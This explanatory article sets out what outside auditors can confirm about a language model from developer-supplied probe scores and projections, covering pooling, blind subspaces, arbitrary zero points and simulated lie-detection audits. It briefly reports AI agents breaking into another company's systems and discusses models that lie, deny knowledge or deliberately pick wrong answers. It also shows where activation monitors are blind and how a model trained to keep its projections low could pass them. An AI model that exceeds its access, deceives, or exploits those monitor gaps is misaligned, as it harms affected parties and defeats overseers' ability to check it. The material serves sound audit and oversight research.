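# What outside auditors can verify from a model's probe scores and projections without access to its weights

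## Probe scores, projections and the auditor's position

An AI audit is a systematic evaluation of an AI system against criteria set in advance, such as a law, an industry standard or a developer's claim about its own product. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) distinguish internal auditors, who work inside the developer's organisation, from external auditors, whom the organisation hires from outside, and third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, whom it does not hire. The term "outside auditor" covers both external and third-party auditors.

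Outside auditors of large language models mostly send the model prompts and study its replies. A developer can also give them numbers computed from the model's internal state as it produced those replies, such as a score of 0.82 from a lie detector or a value of 3 on a scale for sycophancy, which is insincere flattery of the user. The developer keeps both the internal state and the model's weights, the billions of parameters set by training, on its own servers. How much an auditor can verify without access to either depends in part on how the numbers are computed.

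### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives for a token into a new list of the same length. The new list is the token's activation at that layer, and in a large model it has thousands of entries.

A model's weights stay the same between conversations, but its activations are specific to the text it is processing. Each token's activations depend on the tokens before it, so the word "great" has different activations after a user's poem and after a question about tax. Any number that a developer derives from activations therefore describes how the model processed particular texts, and a statement about the model in general requires many such numbers.

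Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use a notation that suits most work of this kind. They pick one layer from the middle of the model and collect an activation of length d for each token, so a text of n tokens gives a table of d × n numbers. If d is 4,000, a 200-token reply gives 800,000 numbers at that layer. A readout is one number that the developer computes from this table and gives to the auditor. The two main kinds are projections and probe scores.

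### Building a direction and projecting onto it

A direction is a fixed list of d numbers that stands for a trait or concept. Researchers usually compute one by running the model on contrasting texts and subtracting the resulting activations. In a very small example from Anthropic's 2024 work on sleeper agents (models with a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on), researchers gave a model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answer "yes", then with the answer "no", and took the difference between the activations on the final tokens.

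Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) uses the same subtraction for character traits, but with a more elaborate procedure. An automated pipeline takes a trait's name and a plain-language description of it, and generates prompts that draw out opposite behaviours, such as flattering and non-flattering replies. The persona vector for sycophancy is the difference in neural activity between those two sets of replies.

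Suppose a toy model's activations have only three entries, and they average (1, 4, 5) over flattering replies and (1, 1, 1) over candid ones. Subtracting the candid average from the flattering one gives the direction v = (0, 3, 4).

Now the model writes a new reply, and one of its tokens has the activation h = (2, 1, 3). The projection of h onto v is

s = v·h / ‖v‖

where v·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and ‖v‖ is the length of v, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Here v·h = 0 + 3 + 12 = 15 and ‖v‖ = 5, so s = 3. Dividing by the length ensures that a direction twice as long gives the same projection.

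A projection has no natural zero or upper limit. In the toy model, the candid average projects to 1.4 and the flattering average to 6.4, so a value of 3 is closer to the candid average. An auditor given only the 3 could not tell whether it was high or low.

### Probe scores

A probe is a small classifier that a developer trains on activations. The developer collects texts with known labels, say "lie" and "honest", records the activations, and fits the classifier to predict the label. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the baseline version as logistic regression on the activations of one layer. Its score for a token is

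p = σ(w·h + b)

where w is a list of d weights, b is a single offset, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. (The probe's weights w are separate from the weights of the language model.) With the same h = (2, 1, 3) and, again invented, w = (0.5, −1, 1) and b = −1.5, the sum inside the brackets is 1.5 and the score is about 0.82.

A linear probe is a projection with a scale and an offset added, because w·h is the projection of h onto w multiplied by the length of w. The direction used for a projection comes from subtracting one average from another, while a probe's direction comes from a search for the weights that best separate the labelled examples. A probe score also looks like a probability, which a projection does not, but a score of 0.82 is at best the probability of a lie among texts like the training examples, with the same proportion of lies.

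Developers also use nonlinear probes. Kramár and colleagues compare linear probes with small neural networks and with attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. These all look the same to the auditor because each produces one number, but a nonlinear probe has no single direction that the auditor could ask to see.

### From many tokens to one number

Both formulas give a value for each token, but the auditor normally gets one value per reply. Combining the token values into one is called pooling, and how it is done can change the result a great deal. In an invented example, a reply has 100 tokens. Ninety-five project to 0.2 on the sycophancy direction, and five consecutive tokens near the end, where the model effusively praises the user's business plan, project to 4.2.

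The mean projection over the reply is 0.4, the maximum is 4.2, and the highest mean over any ten consecutive tokens is 2.2. An exponential moving average that gives equal weight to the new value and the previous average at each token peaks at about 4.1. A developer could report any of these as "the sycophancy projection of the reply", and each would be arithmetically correct.

Kramár and colleagues favour rules that pick out the highest-scoring tokens or windows, because averaging dilutes the signal when harmful content takes up a small part of a long text. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic train their probes on averages over a sliding window, because otherwise one token with a spuriously high activation could flag a whole exchange. Neither group was measuring sycophancy, but the same trade-off applies. A mean suits a trait that is present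 throughout a reply, while a maximum suits one that appears in only a sentence.

The score also depends on whether the mean over tokens is taken before or after σ. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes probes that pool the activations first and apply the weights afterwards. For a linear probe, taking the mean before or after multiplying by w gives the same result. But if two tokens have sums of 0 and 6, applying σ to their mean of 3 gives 0.95, while averaging their separate scores gives 0.75.

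The system often raises a flag when the pooled score exceeds a chosen threshold τ, and an auditor may see only the flag. Without τ, the auditor cannot tell whether an unflagged reply scored just below the threshold or far below it.

### Why developers already have such numbers

The largest developers compute readouts on live traffic for their own purposes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes "activation classifiers" on two of the family's three models, Sol and Terra. If patterns in the model's activations during a reply suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check determines whether to block the reply or resume it. OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. An auditor who compares scores across two models is therefore likely to be comparing two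 different classifiers as well.

The company has since widened their use. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), activation classifiers run at every sampled token and pass possible problems to more expensive automated investigators. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all models at least as capable as Sol, during reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations that involve tools. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards of OpenAI's next model, Astra, as building on those of GPT-5.6. Google has deployed probes against cyber misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. Cunningham and colleagues tested a system with a linear probe as its first stage in "shadow deployment" on Anthropic's production traffic. The system flagged 0.05% of that traffic.

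Probes are attractive because they add only a small calculation to the activations a model already computes to produce a reply. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the computation a language model would need to do the same monitoring, with comparable accuracy.

These systems look for dangerous requests and unauthorised actions rather than character traits, but a sycophancy projection uses the same arithmetic with a different vector. Anthropic tested persona vectors on two small open models and proposed them partly as a way to track a model's traits during conversations and training. A developer that already runs classifiers at every token could log a trait projection with almost no extra computation. An outside auditor would still need access to the logged projection.

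### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box come from software testing and security. With black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs and studies the system's outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as its activations or the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. White-box access gives the auditor full access to the weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output), and lets the auditor fine-tune the model (train it further).

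*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) shaped the present debate. It argued that there are far too many possible inputs to search from outside, so black-box auditors have to guess which prompts matter and miss failures that ordinary test sets do not trigger. They also cannot separate the model's behaviour from the effects of the filters around it. A developer that knows the tests can correct the model's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. White-box access allows stronger attacks, inspection of internal mechanisms, and fine-tuning that can reveal dormant capabilities. The paper also called for "outside-the-box" access to documentation, training data and the developer's internal findings, and for audit reports to state what access the auditor had.

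Cen and Alur, writing the same year, held that every auditor should get at least black-box access, and more only where the question demands it. One of their reasons bears directly on readouts. An auditor who sends a prompt and gets a reply can be certain that the reply came from the system, whereas they considered evidence from other forms of access less conclusive.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that developers often still restrict outside evaluators to black-box access, and proposed three access levels, AL1 to AL3, to make the terms of an evaluation clearer. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that developers resist giving more access because of trade secrecy and privacy. Even in a serious incident, the developer can set narrow terms. The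 same paper reports that after OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked on seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

Readout-only access is a form of grey-box access, close to black-box. Goyal and colleagues define levels of access that start with the reply text, then add word probabilities, and then add hidden layers one at a time from the output inward. Readout-only access matches none of these levels, because the auditor sees a hidden layer only after the developer has reduced it to one number. The simulated auditor in their experiments trains its own probe on whatever it can see, while an auditor with only readouts has to take the probe as given.

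| Access | What the auditor has | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Prompts and replies | Everything inside the model |
| Readout-only | Prompts, replies, and a number or flag for each reply | Weights, activations, and usually the probe or direction |
| Grey-box with activations | The activations as well, so that the auditor can train a probe | Weights and gradients |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients, fine-tuning | Possibly training data and internal documents |

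The access OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, for GPT-5.6 is close to the second row. Under what OpenAI called "extensive grey box access", the institute saw the exact wording of the policies, the written reasoning of the model that reviews flagged content, and the classifiers' labels in real time. In every round, often within hours, its testers found universal jailbreaks, meaning ways around the safeguards that work across many forbidden requests. The labels were useful because the institute was testing the safeguard itself, and testers who obtained forbidden help could be certain it had failed. Auditing sycophancy is harder because the projection is the measuring instrument, the developer built it, and a wrong reading is not obvious.

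### The running example

Suppose a developer is about to release a new version of its assistant. It has run the new version on 400 prompts in which users show their own work or state an opinion and ask for a judgement. It projected the activations at one middle layer onto its sycophancy direction, averaged the projections over the tokens in each reply, and then averaged the results over all 400 replies. The final average is 1.8, compared with 3.1 for the previous version. The developer calls this low and asks an outside auditor to confirm "low sycophancy".

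The auditor receives the 400 prompts, the replies and the projection for each reply. The auditor can also send new prompts through an interface, which returns each reply with its projection. The developer has disclosed the pooling rule but withholds the weights, the activations and the direction.

The auditor has an average of dot products over 400 texts, but is asked to sign a claim about the model's trait level, meaning how strongly the model is disposed to flatter its users.

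## Sorting audit claims by what a single number can carry

"Low sycophancy" could mean that the average of the developer's 400 projections is 1.8, which is an arithmetic claim. It could also mean that the new version flatters users less than the old one did, or that it hardly flatters them at all. The projections support some of these meanings much better than others, so the auditor has to settle on one before judging whether the numbers are enough.

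### Six kinds of claim

The table sorts claims about a readout into six kinds, roughly in order of how much has to be true besides the numbers themselves.

| Kind of claim | In the running example | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | The average projection over these 400 replies is 1.8 | The numbers come from the named model, direction and pooling rule |
| Separation | Flattering replies have higher projections than candid ones | The labels are right, and the test prompts resemble those the claim is about |
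| Change | Sycophancy fell between the two versions | A given projection means the same thing in both versions |
| Level | Sycophancy is low | Someone has calibrated the projection against observed flattery |
| Absence | The model does not flatter users | The projection rises for every form of flattery, and the prompts would draw it out |
| Cause | The model flatters less because its activations moved along this direction | Changing the projection, and nothing else, changes the behaviour |

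The premises accumulate, so a claim that sycophancy fell also needs the premises for computation and separation. A fall in a number unrelated to flattery is of no interest. Cause is a partial exception because it needs a different sort of evidence, and researchers could establish it for a trait whose level nobody has calibrated.

An auditor cannot confirm even a computation claim from the numbers alone, because a list of 400 numbers does not show which model produced it. Cryptography can reduce how much the auditor has to assume. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a test that follows a random path from an output of the network back to its input. At each step, the test checks that the claimed activation agrees with the weights and with the activations feeding into it. The weights are fixed by a cryptographic commitment, which does not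 reveal them. The auditor still has to assume that this commitment is correct, but that is a smaller assumption than trusting the whole computation claim.

A separation claim applies to a readout on a particular set of prompts. Its usual summary is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flattering reply scores above a randomly chosen candid one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC shows that flattery is decodable on those prompts, meaning that a classifier can predict it from the activations. But the readout might be detecting something that only accompanies flattery in the test set, such as exclamation marks.

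Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, distinguish separation from cause using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung holds associations (does A go with B?), the middle rung interventions (does changing A change B?), and the top rung counterfactuals (for this particular input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. If a probe on one layer's activations predicts when a model will refuse a request, researchers may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer could hold some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. Overwriting the activations and seeing the refusals change would support the causal claim, though only for the conditions tested.

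Readouts alone support only claims on the lowest rung. The auditor in the running example can intervene by changing the prompt, but a new prompt changes thousands of activation entries at once. If the reply also changes, the auditor can't tell whether the component along the sycophancy direction caused it.

Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals and judged that readers could take about half of them as stronger than the evidence behind them. That figure depends on how strong a claim they took verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to imply, and they accept that some researchers use these words by convention, without intending a causal meaning.

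### Changes that leave the readout the same

Write δ for a change to an activation h. The projection of the changed activation is

v·(h + δ) / ‖v‖ = v·h / ‖v‖ + v·δ / ‖v‖

Adding δ to an activation h changes its projection onto v by v·δ, so if v·δ = 0, h and h + δ have the same projection. For example, if v = (1, 0, 0), the activations h = (2, 0, 0) and h′ = (2, 5, −3) both project to 2, because they differ by δ = (0, 5, −3) and v·δ = 0. The changes for which v·δ = 0 make up the readout's blind subspace, which has two dimensions in this example and 3,999 in a model with 4,000-entry activations.

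No later processing of the number can recover the difference. *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) makes this point about any safety monitor that begins with a linear map of the activations, however complicated the later steps. A threshold, a moving average or a statistical test receives a 2 in both cases, so it must return the same result. The argument also holds for a linear probe, with its weights w in place of v. A nonlinear probe also assigns the same score to many different activations, but the changes it misses depend on the starting activation and need not form a subspace.

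Each additional independent direction shrinks the blind subspace by only one dimension, so adding a few makes little difference. The monitor Dahlem and Vieira examined on GPT-2, an early language model, left 640 of 768 dimensions uncovered.

In the toy example, h and h′ could lead to very different replies because the model's later layers use all three entries. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. The derivation limits what a readout can rule out, but it does not show that any real model's flattery lies in the blind subspace. A trained model's activations do not take every possible value. And if a developer finds a direction by subtracting the activations for candid replies from those for flattering ones, that direction is, by construction, the average difference between them. If all flattery moved activations in that direction, the 3,999 blind dimensions would not matter.

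But the developer's contrasting replies may cover only some kinds of flattery. A direction built from praise for users' poems could fail to detect that a model flatters users by agreeing with their politics, and the auditor would see low projections on both topics. An absence claim therefore needs a premise about every form of the trait, while a separation claim needs one only about the forms in the test set.

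### Scale, origin and the choice of direction

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by how their numbers can be changed without changing what they mean. Length has a true zero, so a rod that is twice as long as another is twice as long in any unit. Celsius and Fahrenheit have equal steps but a conventional zero. Stevens called these interval scales, and calling one value twice another is meaningless on them.

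A readout has at best the second kind of scale. Dividing by the length of v fixes the unit of a projection, which would otherwise depend on the length chosen for v, but the zero is still a convention. If the developer in the running example decides that candid replies should score about zero and subtracts 1.4 from every score, the old version's average goes from 3.1 to 1.7 and the new version's from 1.8 to 0.4. The difference between the versions is still 1.3, but the percentage drop changes from 42% to 76%. Neither percentage is evidence about the model, so an auditor should not repeat either.

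A probe's offset b has a similar effect. The probe in the previous section had w·h = 3 and b = −1.5, which gave a score of 0.82. With b = −4.5, the same activation scores 0.18, which indicates a probable truth instead of a probable lie. Changing b doesn't change the order of the replies, so the AUROC stays the same. Separation claims therefore hold for any choice of scale and origin. Change claims hold if the developer used the same scale and origin for both versions, and level claims need calibration.

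Stevens also warned that many psychological scales give only an order, and that means computed on them are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. For example, a rise in the projection from 1 to 2 might correspond to slightly warmer wording, while a rise from 4 to 5 might correspond to outright dishonesty about the user's work. The mean of 400 projections would then be a poor guide to the average amount of flattery, even if the projections ranked the replies correctly.

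The direction itself is partly a matter of choice. Developers often support a direction by steering, which means adding it to the activations during a run and checking that the behaviour changes as expected. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that this cannot single out one direction. For small changes, adding v changes the model's output by approximately Jv, where J is a matrix recording how the output responds to each entry of the activation. If some vector u has Ju = 0, then v and v + u steer the model equally well, but the same activation can project differently onto each. For example, with v = (1, 0, 0) and u = (0, 1, 0), the activation h′ = (2, 5, −3) projects to 2 on v and to about 4.9 on v + u.

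A test on two small open models and five traits compared the usual subtraction with a direction found from the variance of the activations. The two directions often had little in common, with cosines from −0.54 to 0.32 (1 means identical and −1 means opposite). Yet the steered outputs always differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. Two vectors that barely affected the model would also produce similar outputs, so this result is weak evidence unless the steering had a clear effect. The proof also holds only within the linear approximation. Still, a successful steering demonstration doesn't rule out that another direction that steers equally well would have given the auditor a different number.

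### Averages that hide events

Pooling loses information in the same way as projection. Suppose one reply has one token that projects to 10 and 99 tokens that project to 0, while another has 100 tokens that each project to 0.1. Both replies have a mean projection of 0.1.

A mean has a larger blind subspace. A mean projection over n tokens stays the same under any set of changes δ₁, …, δₙ for which v·δ₁ + … + v·δₙ = 0, so a rise at one token can cancel falls elsewhere. For a 200-token reply with 4,000 numbers per token, 799,999 of the 800,000 dimensions are blind. The maximum would distinguish the two replies above, at 10 against 0.1, but it would be 10 both for a reply with only one token at 10 and for a reply with all 100 tokens at 10.

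The limits of an average matter most to the auditor when the claim concerns rare events. An average projection of 1.8 over 400 replies could come from a model that was candid in 390 of them and grossly dishonest in ten. The developer supplied one projection per reply, so the auditor can check for such a pattern across replies but not across the tokens within a reply.

### The general limit on tests

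Information theory covers all these losses at once. Let T be the trait level, which the auditor does not know, H the activations on all the test replies, and S the readouts. The mutual information I(T;S) is the average number of bits by which learning S reduces uncertainty about T. If the developer computes S from H and from nothing else related to T, the data-processing inequality gives

I(T;S) ≤ I(T;H)

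No choice of direction, probe or pooling rule can make the readouts more informative about the trait than the activations they came from.

Despite the inequality, readouts can be as useful as activations in practice, because mutual information does not measure how much work it takes to extract an answer. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an encrypted document, which carries as much information about its topic as the plain text but is useless to a reader without the key. An auditor with 400 labelled replies could fit a simple relation between one projection and flattery. Fitting a classifier to 800,000 activation values per reply would be much harder, even though those values contain all the information in the projection and more.

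If two models' readouts have the same distribution on the auditor's prompts, no test of those readouts can tell the models apart better than chance. Suppose one such model, A, is candid and the other, B, is sycophantic, and a test raises an alarm when the readouts fall in some set R. The test's size α is the probability of a false alarm on model A, and its power is the probability of a correct alarm on model B. Both are the probability that the readouts fall in R, which is the same for the two models, so the power equals α. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore catches the sycophantic model 5% of the time.

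In *Information and reference requirements for auditing collider classifiers*, Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) state the same result for software that sorts particle collisions. They call this situation non-identifiability and distinguish it from having too little evidence. If the readout distributions of A and B differ even slightly, more readouts will eventually separate them. Suppose the averages differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the auditor knows model A's distribution exactly. A 5% test then has a power of about 6% with one readout and about 64% with 400 independent readouts. If the distributions are identical, the power stays at 5% even with a million readouts.

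They also warn against changing the reference. If the developer stops judging "low" against the previous version and judges it against a rival's more sycophantic model instead, the claim may become true without any change in the evidence. The auditor should treat it as a new claim.

### What the readout adds to the replies

All these limits apply to readouts taken alone, but the auditor also has the prompts and replies. Gross flattery usually shows in that text, whatever the projection is. The practical value of the readout is what it adds to the text. This is the conditional mutual information I(T;S|Y), the information that the readout S gives about T once the auditor knows the prompts and replies Y.

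Here T can be a label on a single reply, such as whether its praise is insincere. For example, an auditor might have 200 test replies, 100 plainly critical and 100 full of praise. The critical replies contain no insincere praise, so the readout adds no information about them. Half of the praising replies are insincere, but the auditor cannot tell which from the text, so she starts with one bit of uncertainty about each. A probe flags 40 of the 50 insincere replies and 10 of the 50 sincere ones. A flag therefore raises her estimate of the probability that a reply is insincere from 50% to 80%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 20%. The remaining uncertainty is about 0.72 bits, so the readout adds 0.28 bits per praising reply, or 0.14 averaged over all 200.

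Activations depend only on the text and the weights, so someone with the weights could recompute every projection from the prompts and replies. The auditor doesn't have the weights, so the readout provides results they could not compute themselves.

Hewitt and colleagues estimate this contribution by training one classifier on a baseline and another on the baseline combined with the model's internal representation, then subtracting the first classifier's performance from the second's. An auditor could use features of the reply as the baseline and add the projection. Comparing a classifier that has only the projection with one that has only the text would understate what the projection adds, because the projection may lack information that the text already shows. When Hewitt and colleagues used the combined method on the second contextual layer of ELMo, an older language model, their estimate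 of what the layer adds about words' parts of speech rose from 0.16 to 0.20 bits.

Both methods need replies whose true labels are known, and these are hard to get for insincerity. Some evidence suggests that internal access helps with lie detection, a related problem. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, access to one hidden layer was crucial, and further layers added little. However, those experiments used the whole layer, not a single projection.

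### How far many readouts narrow the possibilities

The auditor can also remove some of the ambiguity described above by choosing new prompts. For example, the auditor can send the same poem twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. The difference between the two projections does not depend on where the developer put the zero. If the difference is zero, the model's activations have the same component along the direction in both cases. A difference above zero is harder to interpret, since the direction may respond to any mention of the user's own work. The auditor can compare the two replies to see whether the judgement of the poem also changed.

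Sending more prompts does not shrink the subspace of differences that a projection onto a single direction v misses. If model B's activations differ from model A's on every prompt by a change δ with v·δ = 0, the two models give identical projections however many prompts the auditor sends. But v·δ would have to stay at exactly zero even on prompts that B's developer did not choose. If the difference came from ordinary training, it would probably have some component along v on some prompts, and repeated readouts would reveal it. That reasoning is much weaker if the developer trained the model to keep its projections low. Model B's replies would also have to look candid on every prompt the auditor tried, or the text would expose the model.

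*Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (Nagaraj, 2026) gives a rough upper limit on how much such observations can reveal about a model's weights. A set of m observations, each with at most |Y| possible values, carries at most about m log|Y| bits. Four hundred projections stored at 16 bits each therefore carry at most 6,400 bits. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes up 128 billion bits, so the projections cannot come close to determining its weights.

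Nagaraj calls this a heuristic because it assumes that the weights have been rounded to finite precision and that their uncertainty grows with their number. It also assumes far more weights than observations, but in the paper's own toy model, 160 independent outputs are more than enough to determine 24 parameters. Nagaraj points out that an auditor who can't identify the weights may still be able to detect a particular change in them.

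An auditor does not need to identify the weights, though. Whether a model is more sycophantic than a stated limit is a yes-or-no question, so one bit is enough to answer it. The 6,400 bits are more than enough if they are relevant to that question, but the ceiling doesn't show that they are. For example, four hundred projections from near-identical prompts about poetry may contain almost no information about how the model responds to a user's tax return.

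## Choosing which readouts to ask for

In the running example, the developer chose the prompts, the layer, the direction and the pooling rule, and the auditor accepted all four. She could have asked to change any of them. A better request can yield much more evidence from the same number of replies, but it may also reveal more about the model.

### The developer's prompts or the auditor's

The developer has already run both versions of the assistant on its 400 prompts, so the auditor can ask for both sets of projections and check the fall from 3.1 to 1.8. But the developer knew these prompts while training the new version and may have tuned the model to do well on them, even unintentionally. The auditor can avoid this problem by writing new prompts after the developer has fixed the model. These can also cover forms of flattery that the developer left out, such as agreement with a user's politics.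 If the claim concerns a change, the auditor also needs results from the old version on the new prompts, so the developer has to keep that version available.

The auditor can also submit whole transcripts, each with a prompt and a finished reply, and ask for the model's readouts as it reads them. Goyal and colleagues collected activations this way, replaying stored transcripts through the models that had written them. Replay lets the auditor compare two versions on identical text, so a difference in projection cannot come from a difference in wording. She would still need fresh replies to measure how often a version flatters, because replay only measures how it processes flattery.

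Replay also depends on using the exact message format the model expects. To check this, Goyal and colleagues took 100 transcripts per model and compared the stored reply's log-probability in the correct format and in a deliberately wrong one. It was 3.26 nats per token higher in the correct format on Gemma but only 0.15 higher on Mistral, where the check could easily have missed a formatting error.

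### Three simulated audits

Goyal and colleagues measured how much access helps an auditor, whereas most arguments about auditor access rest on examples of what a given kind of access makes possible. Their simulated auditor is a small neural network that learns to answer an audit question from whatever it can see of a target model. They varied the auditor's access to the target's internals, the amount of data the auditor had, and its compute, measured by the number of parameters in its network. Each time they increased access, they added a block to the network and froze the earlier blocks. They ran every combination of resources 64 times with different data splits and starting values. The results are lower bounds, because a better method might achieve more with the same resources.

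The fairness audit estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes, and the auditor estimated each gap using 4 to 100 queries. More access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on gaps that can range from 0 to 1. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor's network had at least 10,000 parameters. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs.

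An auditor can also check some claims about sycophancy from the model's replies. Suppose the developer claims that the assistant gives a poem the same grade whether the user or a stranger wrote it. A larger allowance of prompts would help the auditor check this more than any readout would.

The manipulation audit tested whether an auditor could detect that a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. It covered 1,500 small classifiers with five inputs each. For each query, the researchers picked a nearby input for which the classifier gave the opposite prediction with similar confidence, and reported the response to that input instead. An auditor who saw only the yes-or-no prediction had an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance. Seeing the logit, the raw score behind the prediction, raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added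 another 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retains details of the input that later layers discard.

The match in confidence made the substitution hard to detect. When the researchers instead took the nearest input with the opposite prediction, its logit was usually close to zero, so the logit alone was enough to detect the substitution almost perfectly.

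These results suggest that an auditor who receives several numbers per reply is more likely to notice a substitution than one who receives only a flag. But the simulated auditor had trained on honest and substituted responses from about 1,050 other classifiers, and no one has a comparable collection for frontier language models. The substitutes were also real responses to other inputs, whereas a dishonest developer could invent numbers. Trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs address substitution more directly.

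### The lie-detection audit

The lie-detection audit is the closest to the running example because it used real language models: Mistral (24 billion parameters), Gemma (27 billion), Llama (70 billion) and Qwen (72 billion). The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public dataset of lies and honest replies. In the main setting, a user asks whether a statement is true, and a hidden instruction tells the model to answer truthfully or deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and got a question wrong that it otherwise gets right. Each model had roughly 5,000 transcripts based on about 450 statements, and no statement appeared in both the training and the test data.

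The auditor started with the text of the user's message and the reply. The next level added eight numbers summarising the reply's log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probability the model assigned to each token. Further levels added hidden layers, starting close to the output. The table gives the AUROC of the largest auditor networks, averaged over the four models.

| What the auditor saw | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
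|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and log-probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus six hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

An auditor with one hidden layer and 100 labelled transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 scored by one with 3,000 labelled transcripts and no hidden layer. Across all combinations, the first hidden layer added 0.13 on average and each later one at most 0.01. Making the auditor's network 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

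The averages don't show how much results differed between models. From the text alone, a network of 2,000 parameters reached 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, so full access added 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral. On Mistral, more data could also make up for a lack of access to hidden layers. The largest networks reached 0.88 with 3,000 transcripts and log-probabilities, compared with 0.85 with 100 transcripts and a hidden layer. An access rule based on Gemma could therefore leave an auditor of Mistral with too little evidence.

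"Hidden-layer access" here gave the auditor much less than the full activations. The researchers averaged each reply's activations over its tokens and multiplied the result by a fixed random matrix, so the auditor in effect received 256 readouts, each a mean projection onto a random direction. Llama's and Qwen's activations have 8,192 entries, so this was 3% as many numbers as the averaged activation contained. The "first" hidden layer meant the first one the auditor saw, which was 97% of the way through the network.

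Compressing the averaged activation to 256 numbers lowered the AUROC only slightly. The researchers also fitted logistic regressions on text, log-probabilities and one hidden layer, with and without the compression. With 3,000 transcripts, the AUROC on Mistral was 0.971 with the 256 numbers and 0.994 with the full averaged activation. On the other three models, the difference was under 0.01.

The trained network then reduces all its inputs to one score per reply, and the AUROC measures how well that score separates lies from honest replies. A developer with good labels could therefore give an auditor only that score and lose almost none of the signal about the kind of lies the probe learned from.

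### New kinds of lie

The same probes did much worse on other kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues tested them, without retraining, on three more settings from Liars' Bench. In one, a user with harmful intentions asks whether the model knows the answer to a dangerous question, and the model falsely denies it. In another, the model deliberately chooses the wrong answer to a dangerous multiple-choice question. In the third, it lies about its own character. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the original kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones.

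The wrong-choice setting shows how unhelpful extra access can be. These are the AUROCs after training on 3,000 transcripts, averaged over network sizes:

| Model | Text only | With log-probabilities | With six hidden layers as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Mistral | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Qwen | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

On Llama and Mistral, the eight log-probability numbers transferred better than any readout that included hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues suggest that these numbers describe the model's output in general terms, while a hidden layer gives a probe more opportunity to learn features specific to the lies in its training data. On Qwen, however, the best result in this setting, 0.78, used one hidden layer.

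More training data sometimes made transfer worse too. Training on 3,000 transcripts instead of 100 lowered the transfer AUROC of probes with hidden layers by 0.015 to 0.028 on average. The AUROC fell for seven of the eleven combinations of model and test set and rose for the other four.

The probes may have learned cues other than the lie itself. The researchers replayed each transcript with its hidden instruction in place, so the activations could also reflect the order to deceive. On Llama, transfer was best to the setting in which the model misdescribes itself, where the hidden instruction can also tell it to lie. On Qwen, the probe scored 0.87 on denials of knowledge when the honest replies were mostly admissions such as "Yes". Its score fell to 0.62 when the researchers kept only the replies that denied knowledge, honest or not, though only 47 of those replies were honest. Much of the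 earlier success may have come from distinguishing "Yes" from "I don't know".

An auditor who receives only readouts may be relying on a probe that works well on the kind of behaviour it was trained to detect and barely at all on others. The experiment did not test a projection onto a single trait direction. It also did not retrain the probes on the new lies, so it does not show how much a block of readouts would help an auditor who had labels for them. The experiment covered only lying, and sycophancy may be easier or harder to detect.

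### A declared probe or a block of projections

The auditor can ask for the score of a declared probe, which the developer has fixed and described before the test. She then needs no training data of her own. Scores from different audits of the same model can be compared, and neither side can adjust the probe after seeing the results. But the developer chooses the probe's labels and which forms of flattery they cover.

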